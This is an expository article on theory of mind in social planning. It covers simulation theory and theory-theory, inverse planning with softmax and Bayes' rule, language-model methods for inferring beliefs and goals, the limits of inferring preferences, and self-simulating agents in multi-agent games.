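# Simulating other people's intentions and emotions to plan social interactions

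## What it means to simulate another mind, and when a planner needs to

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain, predict and influence what others do by attributing mental states to them, such as beliefs, desires and emotions. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Philosophers also call it mindreading or folk psychology. Most adults use it without noticing. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting his pockets at the front door infers that he wants his keys and doesn't know where they are.

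Simulating another mind can help an agent plan its own actions as well as interpret behavior it has already observed. The agent can keep a partner model, which is an estimate of another agent's goals, beliefs, expectations and feelings. In forward simulation, it runs that model on a situation that has not happened yet to predict what the other agent would do or feel. In social planning, it does this for each action it might take and chooses by the predicted effects on what the other agent thinks, feels and does, as a person might when rehearsing a difficult phone call.

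Psychologists have mostly tested prediction, as in the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983. In its best-known version, a child watches a puppet, Sally, put a toy in one place and leave the room. Another puppet, Anne, moves the toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, children begin to answer correctly at around four, while three-year-olds typically name the place where the toy really is. A child passes by predicting correctly and doesn't have to act on the prediction.

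### Grace, Harold and the food truck

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that this tradition leaves out much of what theory of mind is for. In their example, Harold usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning and doesn't know that it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace knows, so she can predict that he will walk to the north lot and be disappointed. If she decides to spare him the walk, she has a different problem, which is to find something to say or do that will send him to the south lot.

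Grace might deal with Harold in any of three ways. One is to use a statistical predictor, a record of which events tend to occur together. Grace has watched many lunches and knows that when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to wherever he last saw the truck. That record predicts his behavior correctly today and would pass the false-belief task, though it contains no notion of belief. But it fails when the situation is new. Grace may know from past lunches how Harold reacts to an empty lot, but not how he would react to finding his grandmother there.

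Grace may also have habits. If Harold smiles whenever she uses a certain turn of phrase, and she enjoys the smile, she will use the phrase more often. This kind of learning, called model-free reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever action brought a reward without storing any expectation of what the action leads to. So Grace's habit can influence what Harold does, but she can't use it to predict what he will do next, and it tends to persist after she stops wanting the result.

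This leaves a causal model of the mind, in which perceptions produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce plans, actions and feelings. Harold saw the truck in the north lot, so he believes it is there, and because he wants Lebanese food, he will go north. Grace can run this model forward to predict what he will do, and she can also search it for a place to intervene.

Ho and colleagues suppose that people use all three, and that habit accounts for a large part of daily social life. Planning with the causal model is slow and effortful, partly because the planner has to hold several possible actions in mind and compare them.

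### Why choosing an intervention takes a causal model

Suppose that Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. His using the south door then strongly predicts that he will go to the south lot, so a planner that relied only on correlations might urge him to use that door. Harold would do so and then turn north, because he would still believe the truck was there. His choice of door and his destination are correlated because both depend on where he thinks the truck is, so changing the door doesn't change the destination. In the notation of causal inference, P(goes south | uses south door) is high while P(goes south | do(uses south door)) is low, where "do" marks something that Grace causes rather than observes. Telling Harold to look out of the south window would work, because he can see the truck from there.

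In the opposite case, Grace wants Harold to find the truck without tipping off Luke, who shares their office. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes. Grace could not get this idea from a record of past lunches, because T-shirts have no regular connection with Lebanese lunches. She finds it because her model has separable parts. She can leave Harold's belief about the truck alone and give him a different reason to walk toward it.

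The example shows more about novelty than about intervention. If Grace had already pushed Harold through the south door a dozen times, a tally of the results would be enough to warn her off, even though it contained no beliefs or desires. But it could not have given her the T-shirt lie, because she had never tried it. The case for modelling minds is therefore strongest when the goal or the constraints are new. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) makes a similar case for machines, which need a way to predict people in rare situations that their data barely cover. The paper also acknowledges that if a machine builds its theory of mind from observation too, it is an open question how the theory can overcome the gaps in what the machine has observed.

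It is also not easy to tell by observing someone which of the three methods they used. Ho and colleagues list this as an unsolved question. They also note that existing experiments on planning give people only a narrow range of actions, so the experiments rarely test the hard part, which is finding an action like the T-shirt lie among countless alternatives.

### Expected utility and a few other terms

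Planning, in this sense, means picking the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the planner's lights, and expected utility is the average over outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome)

Here are some invented numbers for Grace. Harold finding the truck is worth 10 to her, and Luke finding out costs her 8.

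| Grace's action | Chance Harold goes south | Chance Luke finds out | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce where the truck is | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9.5 − 7.2 = 2.3 |
| Urge Harold to use the south door | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Mention free T-shirts | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7.0 − 0.8 = 6.2 |

The lie scores higher overall, although it is less likely than the plain truth to get Harold to his lunch. The sums are easy once Grace has the two columns of probabilities, but those are hard to estimate, and she needs forward simulation to do it.

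A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation it may meet, or the probability of each possible action. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a prediction of what the others will do. If Grace's predictions are as above, her best response is the lie. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a network trained to continue text, to choose its actions. The rest of the program gives the model a text description of the situation, carries out the action it chooses, and returns the result as text.

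### Two senses of "simulation"

Engineers use "simulation" to mean running any model forward. A weather simulation applies equations to stored measurements without producing any actual rain or wind. Grace could simulate Harold in this sense by applying a set of rules about how he behaves.

Philosophers of mind usually mean something narrower by simulation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed in 1986 that people understand others by using their own minds as the model, and Alvin Goldman did so a few years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) illustrates this with chess. To work out my opponent's next move, I imagine having her position and aims, decide on a move, and attribute that move to her. My decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that it takes pretend beliefs and desires as input and I don't act on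 the result.

Susan Hurley proposed distinguishing the two senses by whether the simulator reuses the mechanism that produces the real thing. Suppose Lisa is looking at a banana. One person pictures a banana, using the visual system she normally sees with. Another has extensive knowledge of vision and reasons her way to the same image. Only the first person simulates Lisa in the philosophers' sense. Goldman objected that reuse can't be enough, because picturing the Golden Gate Bridge also reuses the visual system but doesn't simulate Lisa seeing a banana. The encyclopedia's working definition therefore requires both reuse and resemblance.

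Forward simulation, as defined above, has the broad meaning that engineers give it. Self-simulation is the special case in which an agent applies its own decision-making process to another agent's situation.

### Simulation theory against theory-theory

According to the rival view, theory-theory, people attribute mental states by applying general knowledge about minds, most of it tacit. A typical piece of this knowledge is that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Some theory-theorists, such as Alison Gopnik, think children build up this knowledge as scientists do, by testing and revising hypotheses. Others, such as Alan Leslie, think much of it matures from an innate module.

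Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, describe a case that theory-theory and simulation theory explain differently. You meet an acquaintance who you know has just suffered an injustice, and she is flushed and frowning. According to theory-theory, you conclude that she is angry by combining what you see with stored generalisations, such as that people who suffer injustice tend to be angry. According to simulation theory, you imagine how you would feel after the same treatment and attribute that feeling to her.

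The main argument for simulation is that you already have a decision-making system, so you don't need to store a description of one as well. You can quickly predict what someone will do after losing a credit card by asking yourself what you would do. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tries to write down a principle that would make the same prediction, and the principle runs through several nested conditions before trailing off into "etc., etc."

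Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is theory in disguise. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine happening depends on what I know about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be you should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that I am much more like you than like a bridge, so I can run a process similar to yours without being able to describe it. Frank Jackson replied that I must then be assuming that people are psychologically alike, which is itself a piece of theory. But the method requires only that the similarity be real, and the simulator need not know about it.

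That answer seems right for two people, but less so for an artificial agent, whose decision-making may resemble a person's in only some respects. Cuzzolin proposes as a principle that a machine with no evidence about someone should start from its own thinking process. This is a reasonable place to start, but its reliability depends on how closely the machine's thinking resembles the person's, and a close resemblance isn't guaranteed.

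Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued against simulation theory by citing experiments in which people systematically mispredict what others will do, even though predictor and target presumably decide in much the same way and the predictor seems to have the right inputs. A faulty theory of psychology would easily explain such errors, but simulation should not produce them if it runs independently of what the simulator knows about psychology. Simulation theorists dispute both the methods and the interpretation of these experiments. Their account predicts a different error, projection, in which the simulator mistakenly attributes her own knowledge, preferences or feelings to someone else.

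Many theorists have since settled on a mixture of simulation and theory. Heal divides the work between them most clearly. If I know that you want sushi and believe you can get it by calling a certain restaurant, I can run your reasoning through mine and conclude that you will call. But if I know only that you have taken a certain drug, my own reasoning is no help, because the drug doesn't work by giving you reasons, and I have to know its effects. Goldman also allows theory a role in choosing the pretend inputs that start a simulation. A mixture is the sensible option for a planner, which doesn't have to rely on one source of predictions.

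Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, restates simulation theory in a simpler form. In Goldman's version, the simulator produces a pretend state, looks inward to classify it, and then judges that the other person is in the same state. Gordon thinks that a brain under pressure to save energy would skip the last two steps. On his account, the brain explains someone's action by inverse planning, working out which goals and beliefs would have made the action a sensible choice, and it does so with the same system that plans its own actions. By default, it doesn't adjust that system's inputs for the other person. If there is a puddle in the path, the brain treats the puddle as a fact for the other person's planning as well as its own. It can then explain that she stepped aside because there was a puddle, without considering her beliefs.

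Gordon compares this to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the last and only the differences need storing. The observer corrects her model of another person when his behaviour doesn't fit it. If a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into the puddle, she represents his ignorance by disconnecting the puddle from her model of him. Representing a false belief takes a further edit. If someone has moved a woman's treasure without her knowledge, the observer predicts her behaviour by removing the fact of the move and adding an "as if" fact, that the treasure is still where she left it. The extra work would explain a pattern that Gordon takes from the psychologist Jonathan Phillips and colleagues: young children and non-human primates can attribute knowledge but not belief, and nobody shows the reverse.

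None of this refutes the theory-theory. By Gordon's own account, the researchers who developed inverse planning as a formal theory of mind accept that simulation would explain their data just as well. One of them, Rebecca Saxe, wrote to him that most everyday explanations do cite facts rather than beliefs. They still disagree about whether the brain runs its own planner or a description of one, and behaviour alone has not settled the question. Either way, an agent can start with the world as it knows it, then adjust for differences in the other person's knowledge, position or wants. Gordon expects this method to work best within small, close-knit groups and to need extensive correction between people from distant cultures.

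### The objection that people rarely need to read minds

Interactionists, a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, think that theory-theorists and simulationists have both misdescribed social life. In *Understanding Others*, Gallagher (2008) rejects their shared assumptions that minds are hidden behind behaviour and that theorising or simulating is the primary and pervasive way of getting at them. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008), he argues that people often perceive another's intentions and feelings directly. In *Inference or interaction* (2008), he adds that mindreading never replaces the ways infants engage with others, which remain the ordinary basis of adult understanding. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) go further and argue that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy, so that people make sense of each other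 jointly.

The everyday examples are persuasive. Drivers can predict one another because they all follow the rule of keeping to one side of the road. A diner deals with a waiter by knowing what waiters do. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez adds tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates at first and then copies whatever their partner did last time. The player can do this by remembering one move, without considering what the partner thinks or feels.

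*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) applies the objection to robots. It argues that a raised hand becomes a greeting only when the other person responds to it as one, so robots should learn policies for entering, sustaining and repairing interactions instead of reconstructing hidden states. Jung expects robots built on theory of mind to reach a plateau, but does not dismiss the approach. Part of the evidence is that language models give sensible replies merely by predicting what plausibly comes next, and that self-driving cars can negotiate traffic by modelling social dynamics. But a language model may also have learned to track beliefs while learning to predict text. And the driving research that Jung cites, by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in 2016, does model what the human driver wants, because it predicts her actions by assuming that she maximises a reward function fitted to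 human driving.

Overgaard and Michael are willing to concede the example of the waiter, but they offer a first date as a counterexample. Each person watches the other for signs of boredom or pleasure and tries to work out what the other is thinking. Asking "what are you feeling?" every few minutes would not be a good substitute. People on dates read minds because they care about the other person's thoughts and feelings, not because some smoother form of contact has broken down. Directly perceiving that someone is angry may itself depend on unconscious theorising or simulation, in which case direct perception is not an alternative to either.

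They also re-examine an experiment that interactionists use to argue that interaction can replace individual thinking. Two blindfolded people each moved a sensor along a shared virtual line and felt a tap on the finger whenever it crossed the other person's sensor, a "shadow" that copied that sensor's movements at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. Most clicks landed on the other person, but on any given encounter, participants were as likely to click when they met the shadow as when they met the person. They scored well because two people searching for each other keep running into each other, which gave them more chances to be right, though each participant still had to judge whom or what they had met.

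The objection therefore limits where mindreading is needed, roughly as Ho and colleagues would. Habits and statistical predictors can handle rules of the road, restaurant routines and tit-for-tat. Bermúdez himself holds that people fall back on reasoning about beliefs and desires when a situation turns "opaque" and the routines fail. Mindreading is also needed whenever the planner's goal is a state of someone's mind, as on a first date. Planners should still keep Jung's point that acting is also a way to learn about the other person, because the response carries information that no bystander could have collected.

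### The steps of the task

For Grace, or for an artificial agent in her position, the work comes in this order:

1. Infer what Harold wants and believes from what he has done, and record it in a partner model.
2. Where the evidence is thin, fill the gaps by asking what she would want, believe or do in his place, and take out whatever is true only of her.
3. Predict how he will feel about each way things might turn out, as well as what he will do.
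4. Run the model forward for each action open to her and choose by the predicted reaction.
5. Compare what Harold actually does with the prediction, and revise the model.

This assumes that Harold is not thinking about Grace. He may wonder why she is suddenly interested in free T-shirts. If Luke suspects that she is hiding something, he may pretend not to care about lunch so that she talks more freely. And if everyone in the office is choosing a lot by guessing which one the others will avoid, Grace cannot treat anyone's lunch plan as fixed when she tries to predict it.

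## Inferring what someone wants and believes from what they do

An agent that needs a model of its partner usually has to build it from the partner's behaviour. The standard method is inverse planning, which works backwards from an action to the goals and beliefs behind it. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand each other, and engineers have since built it into machines for the same purpose.

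### The calculation

Maya shares a kitchen with the observer. Tea is in the left cupboard and coffee is in the right, and one morning she opens the left one. The observer wants to know which drink she is looking for.

The observer starts by listing the hypotheses and giving each a prior, which is its probability before she moved. Here there are two, tea and coffee, at 0.5 each. Then the observer works out how likely each hypothesis made the action. This takes a forward simulation of Maya with that goal, plus an assumption about how reliably she picks her best option. The usual assumption is softmax choice:

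P(a | g, b) = exp(β × EU(a | g, b)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′ | g, b))

Here g is her goal, b is what she believes, and EU(a | g, b) is the expected utility of action a given that goal and those beliefs. The sum runs over every action a′ she could take. The parameter β sets how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action.

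Finally, the observer updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior by the likelihood just computed and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(g, b | a) = P(a | g, b) × P(g, b) / Σ P(a | g′, b′) × P(g′, b′)

Suppose opening the cupboard with the drink she wants is worth 1 to Maya and opening the other is worth 0. With β = 2, someone who wants tea opens the left cupboard with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, and someone who wants coffee does so with probability 0.12. The priors are equal and cancel, so seeing Maya open the left cupboard raises the probability that she wants tea from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 0.5, people choose less reliably, so the same choice is weaker evidence and raises the probability only to 1.65 / 2.65 = 0.62.

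Suppose she opens the left cupboard again the next morning. If she wants the same drink every day and chooses afresh each time, the odds from the two mornings multiply. At β = 2, they rise from 7.39:1 to 54.6:1, a probability of 0.98. At β = 0.5, where she chooses less reliably, the probability reaches only 0.73, and it would take four such mornings to reach the 0.88 that one morning gives at β = 2. If she opens the left cupboard out of habit, the second morning adds much less evidence.

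If an observer instead assumed that people always take their best option, a single slip would reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) gives a related reason for using softmax in PsychSim, a platform for simulating social agents. An agent's models of the others leave out some variables to save computation, and softmax tolerates the resulting errors better.

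The same survey points out that a PsychSim agent interprets everything it observes as the pursuit of some goal, even behaviour that comes from a random process. Softmax does not fix this weakness. The observer in the kitchen has this problem too. If Maya was looking for biscuits, the calculation still gives 0.88 for tea, because biscuits were not on the list of possible goals.

### When a false belief explains more than an odd desire

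Now suppose that Maya has drunk tea nearly every morning for months, so the prior for tea is 0.95. Last night, while she was out, someone swapped the contents of the two cupboards. The observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she has heard about it. She opens the left cupboard, which now holds the coffee. With β = 2:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of opening left | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
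| Wants tea, doesn't know about the swap | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.949 |
| Wants tea, knows | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| Wants coffee, knows | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| Wants coffee, doesn't know | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

An outdated belief about the tea is a more likely explanation than a sudden taste for coffee. Both would explain the action equally well, but the belief was 76 times as probable before the action.

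If Maya watched the swap, only the two hypotheses in which she knows about it remain, and the probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.05 to 0.28. It is still most likely that she wanted tea and opened the wrong door by mistake. But if the observer had assumed β = 4, the probability of coffee would be 0.74, and the observer would conclude that her taste had probably changed.

The results in the table depended mostly on the prior on her beliefs, and that prior has to come from somewhere. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as inputs. They propose deriving beliefs from a record of what the person came across, in what order, from whom, and how credible it was. In their example, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She will believe it contains chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has already told her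 to ignore the label.

### Do people reason this way?

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared a fuller version of the calculation with people's judgements. Their model also covers what a person can see from where he stands and how he revises his beliefs when he sees it:

P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

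D stands for his desires, S for the situation, V for what he sees, and A for what he does. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking, and B is the pair. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each step takes a little effort, so a detour is evidence that he expected something worth the walk.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. In one scene, he can see the Korean truck from the door. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers and the model both inferred that he liked Mexican food best and had expected the Mexican truck to be around the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

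In the second experiment, 176 people saw only the walker's path. They knew which of three food carts the walker liked best and least, and had to work out where each cart stood. Baker and colleagues also ran three cruder models. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
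| Walker always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall and worked the same way in both experiments, whereas the motion-cue model needed 10 fitted weights for the first and 48 for the second. Still, the motion-cue model predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. The full model's 0.91 correlation for desires also overstates how well it predicted individual scenes. The 73 scenes fall into seven basic types, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.07). They had also excluded five of the original 78 scenes because no rational walker would have behaved that way.

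The student was a triangle on a screen with no real desires, so the experiments can measure whether the model's inferences agree with viewers' but not whether they are accurate. Baker and colleagues note that people may plan efficiently when they walk to lunch, but observers may also expect rational behaviour in settings where people plan badly. The best-fitting β, 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, describes how reliable viewers assumed the walker to be.

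### Getting the hypotheses from a language model

All this worked because someone had listed the trucks and parking spots in advance. According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the main weakness of inverse planning is that someone has to specify by hand how the world works, what people value and how they choose, and performance can drop when real behaviour differs from the specification. The main strength is that beliefs and desires are separate variables, so a planner can change one and recompute, as Grace did when she thought of the T-shirts.

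A language model can write the list instead. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called thought-tracing, which first turns a story into a sequence of situations, actions and perceptions. At each step, the model writes four hypotheses in ordinary sentences about what the person is thinking. It then rates how likely the person's action would be if each hypothesis were true, on a six-step scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings replace the softmax formula and become the hypotheses' weights. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four from the current ones in proportion to their weights, which discards weak hypotheses and duplicates strong ones. If the four become too similar, the model paraphrases them.

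Kim and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024 and early 2025. The method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on reworded false-belief stories from 59.5% to 76.0%. The best score for o1, OpenAI's larger reasoning model at the time, was 73.0%, and it used many more tokens (the chunks of text models read and write). On MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching a home for an object, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.0%, and to 69.0% when the model also reasoned step by step before answering, but o1 scored 76.5% on its own.

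Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On the false-belief stories, GPT-4o's score fell by 16.2 points without the step that works out what the person perceived, but by only 4.2 without the weights. So the Bayesian part of the method mattered less than keeping track of what the person could see.

The method also got goals wrong. When someone searching a room kept coming across the same object and leaving it there, the language models tended to mistake it for the one she wanted. Inverse planning gives the opposite answer, since a person who wanted the object would probably have picked it up.

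Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, stay closer to Bayes' rule. A language model chooses which mental variables to include, suggests a few values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program then combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. It starts with the smallest plausible model and only the last moment of the story, and expands either one when the answer is still too uncertain. It scores a model M by

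U(M) = −H − α|M|

where H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is 0.02. The search stops once U reaches −0.693, which is the score of a fair coin toss with no deduction for variables.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the bouquet. A model with only the state of the roses, her observation and her belief gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, for a score of −0.733. When the program adds her action and her goal, the probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so it stops. Because this rule favors confidence, a model that gives a high probability to a wrong answer will also stop the search. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes misses a relevant variable, and that the language model estimates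 likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses are similar.

Across five sets of test questions, GPT-4o averaged 63.4% alone and 80.9% with AutoToM, close to the 82.7% it reached with a model structure specified by hand. The largest gain was on MMToM-QA, from 44.0% to 75.5%, although only 62.3% of the answers about goals were right. AutoToM made about 30 calls to the language model and used 11,300 tokens per question on average.

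Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, object that such methods scale poorly. They have a language model rewrite the story once, as a table of who saw and did what, and then answer from the story and the table together. This raised o1's score on MMToM-QA from 72.5% to 78.5%. These results can't reliably rank the three methods, because each team used different questions and wordings. Without any of the methods, GPT-4o scored 44.0% on MMToM-QA when tested by Zhang and colleagues, 56.5% when tested by Kim and colleagues, and 65.2% when tested by Zhou and colleagues, who had it reason step by step. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores show how much the added structure helped models of that period.

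Work from 2026 mostly tries to reduce the computation the inference needs or to use it in live interaction. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output hypotheses and their probabilities directly, because planning forward from every possible state of mind can take too much computation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out which structure its human partner is trying to build. One call to a language model predicts what the partner would do under each candidate goal, and another compares the predictions with what the partner did. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) asks language models directly how likely each goal is. In one block-stacking problem, GPT-4o correctly identified the most likely goal after one move. In another case, a model rated the one action it had seen as uninformative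 and gave all the candidate goals equal probability, which is the correct result under Bayes' rule if they were equally likely to begin with.

### Unusual preferences or poor reasoning

None of these methods settles whether Maya, having watched the swap, made a slip or wanted coffee. Watching her on more mornings would help only if the observer already knew something about how she chooses. In the softmax formula, β and utility appear only as a product, so someone with β = 2 who values the tea at 1 behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 who values it at 2. Both behave exactly like someone with β = −2 who values it at −1, a person who dislikes tea and reliably picks what she dislikes.

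*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this in general. It divides a person into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed policy. This is trivial to prove, because one such planner ignores its input and always outputs π. Further observation can't help, because the paper already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

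Preferring simpler accounts does not rule out such absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and by this measure the absurd accounts do very well. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to do what she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and everything she does is what she wanted at that moment. A third is that she hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option. Each needs a program little longer than a description of her behaviour, and every correct account has to contain that much information anyway.

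An account that we would recognise as true has to include the strength of each of her biases, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this from informal arguments. They prove that reversing the sign of both planner and reward leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the account's length, if the programming language is reasonable, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

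How much the choice of account matters depends on what the partner model is for. An observer who already knows Maya's whole policy and only wants to predict her actions can use any of the accounts. A real observer has seen only a few mornings, so the choice affects the predictions. For example, if she made a slip, she will probably go to the other cupboard tomorrow. And an observer who wants to make her a drink has to know which one she likes.

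### What narrows it down

The observer can gather evidence other than Maya's unprompted choices. If it is unclear whether she knows about the swap, the observer can tell her about it and see whether she changes cupboards. Her face when she opens the door is also evidence, since disappointment would point to tea. The observer can also listen to what she says or ask her what she wants. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes a system, CLIPS, that infers a person's goal from actions and spoken instructions together, using a language model to score how likely the instruction would be under each possible plan. The arithmetic is the same as before, with one more likelihood to multiply. Suppose Maya says she fancied a change, and she would say so half the time if she wanted coffee but only one time in fifty if she had made a slip. The probability that she wanted coffee then rises from 0.28 to 0.91.

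Those two likelihoods are also assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. People may also answer or act to mislead. Asking people what they want helps a great deal in practice, but only because the observer already assumes that they mostly know and mostly say so.

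Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The most common one, which underlies softmax choice with a positive β, is that people tend to choose what is better for them and that their mistakes are random. It fails when the mistakes are systematic. If someone stays up later than she meant to every night, an observer who assumes this would conclude that she prefers to be tired. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore included specific biases in the model, such as overvaluing the near future, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. An observer can also learn how a person errs in tasks where the goal is hardly in doubt, such as chess, and use that to infer what she wants when her goal is unclear, assuming that she errs in much the same way in both.

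People face the same problem when they judge one another, yet they often agree about who wants what and who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour.

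## Using oneself as the model of someone else

Before the observer in Maya's kitchen can infer anything from what she does, the observer has to assume something about how she chooses. The nearest available model is the observer's own way of choosing. In self-simulation, an agent takes the policy it uses for its own decisions, replaces the inputs that differ for the other person, runs it, and reads off the resulting action as a prediction. The inputs that most often differ are the goal, what the person knows, and where she is:

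P(Maya does a) = π(a | Maya's goal, Maya's knowledge, Maya's position)

Here π is the observer's own policy, with nothing about it changed except what goes in.

Take the morning after someone swapped the contents of the cupboards, before Maya has opened either. The coffee is now on the left and the tea on the right. The observer saw the swap and would want coffee. Maya wants tea and hasn't heard about the swap. With β = 2, as before, the observer's policy gives these predictions:

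| Inputs to the observer's policy | Chance of opening the left cupboard |
|---|---|
| Observer's goal, observer's knowledge | 0.88 |
| Maya's goal, observer's knowledge | 0.12 |
| Maya's goal, Maya's knowledge | 0.88 |

An observer who makes no corrections gets the right answer by luck, because the two differences cancel, but one who corrects only the goal is confidently wrong. So a partial correction can be worse than none, and one successful prediction is poor evidence that the inputs were right.

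### Why it is cheap, and when it works

Self-simulation needs no data about how Maya decides, because the observer already has a policy and can reuse it. Gordon thinks the brain does this while planning its own actions, since people would otherwise have to stop what they were doing whenever they interpreted someone else. He cites motor contagion, in which watching another person's movement interferes with making one's own, especially when the movement is aimed at a visible goal. This suggests that the two tasks compete for the same machinery, though it is stronger evidence about actions like reaching for a cup than about working out what someone believes.

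The method is accurate if the other person decides in much the same way as the simulator, and the simulator has replaced every relevant input with the other person's. The simulator also needs a policy that works in the other person's position. A driver who has never ridden a motorcycle can imagine being on one but may still be unable to predict when the rider will brake.

### Inferring a goal with one's own network

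Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built self-simulation into agents that play games on a grid. Each player has a goal that the other can't see, and the reward depends on both goals. An agent chooses its moves with a neural network f, and uses the same network to predict the other player:

own move: f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other; θ)

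other player's move: f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)

The network's weights, θ, are the same in both lines. The two states, s_self and s_other, describe the same board and differ only in which player is marked as the one to move. The agent's own goal is z_self, and z̃_other is its current guess at the other player's goal. The guess starts evenly spread over the possible goals. After the other player moves, the agent runs the second line and adjusts z̃_other to make that move more probable, without changing the weights. It makes ten adjustments per turn, then chooses its own move as if the most likely goal were the true one. This is inverse planning with the agent's own network as the planner, except that the agent acts on a single best guess.

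In the coin game, each of the two players has a color, and a third color belongs to neither. Both players receive the same reward: the square of the number of coins they collect together in one player's color, plus the square of the number in the other player's color, minus the square of the number in the third color. If they collect four coins of each player's color, they score 16 + 16 = 32. If they collect four of one player's color, two of the other's and two of the third, they score 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. Knowing the partner's color therefore helps a player raise the score.

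The self-simulating agents collected significantly more coins in the partner's color than useless coins. Three comparison agents that did not explicitly estimate the partner's goal collected both kinds equally often, even though two of them had learned to predict the partner's next move about half the time. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, the self-simulating agent won about 75–80% of its games against the comparison agents, which won 15–20%. An agent that was told its opponent's goal beat the self-simulating agent by a large margin.

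The advantage was smaller in a game where one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent could use its own network to interpret a partner walking toward a door only after it had learned to walk toward doors itself. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

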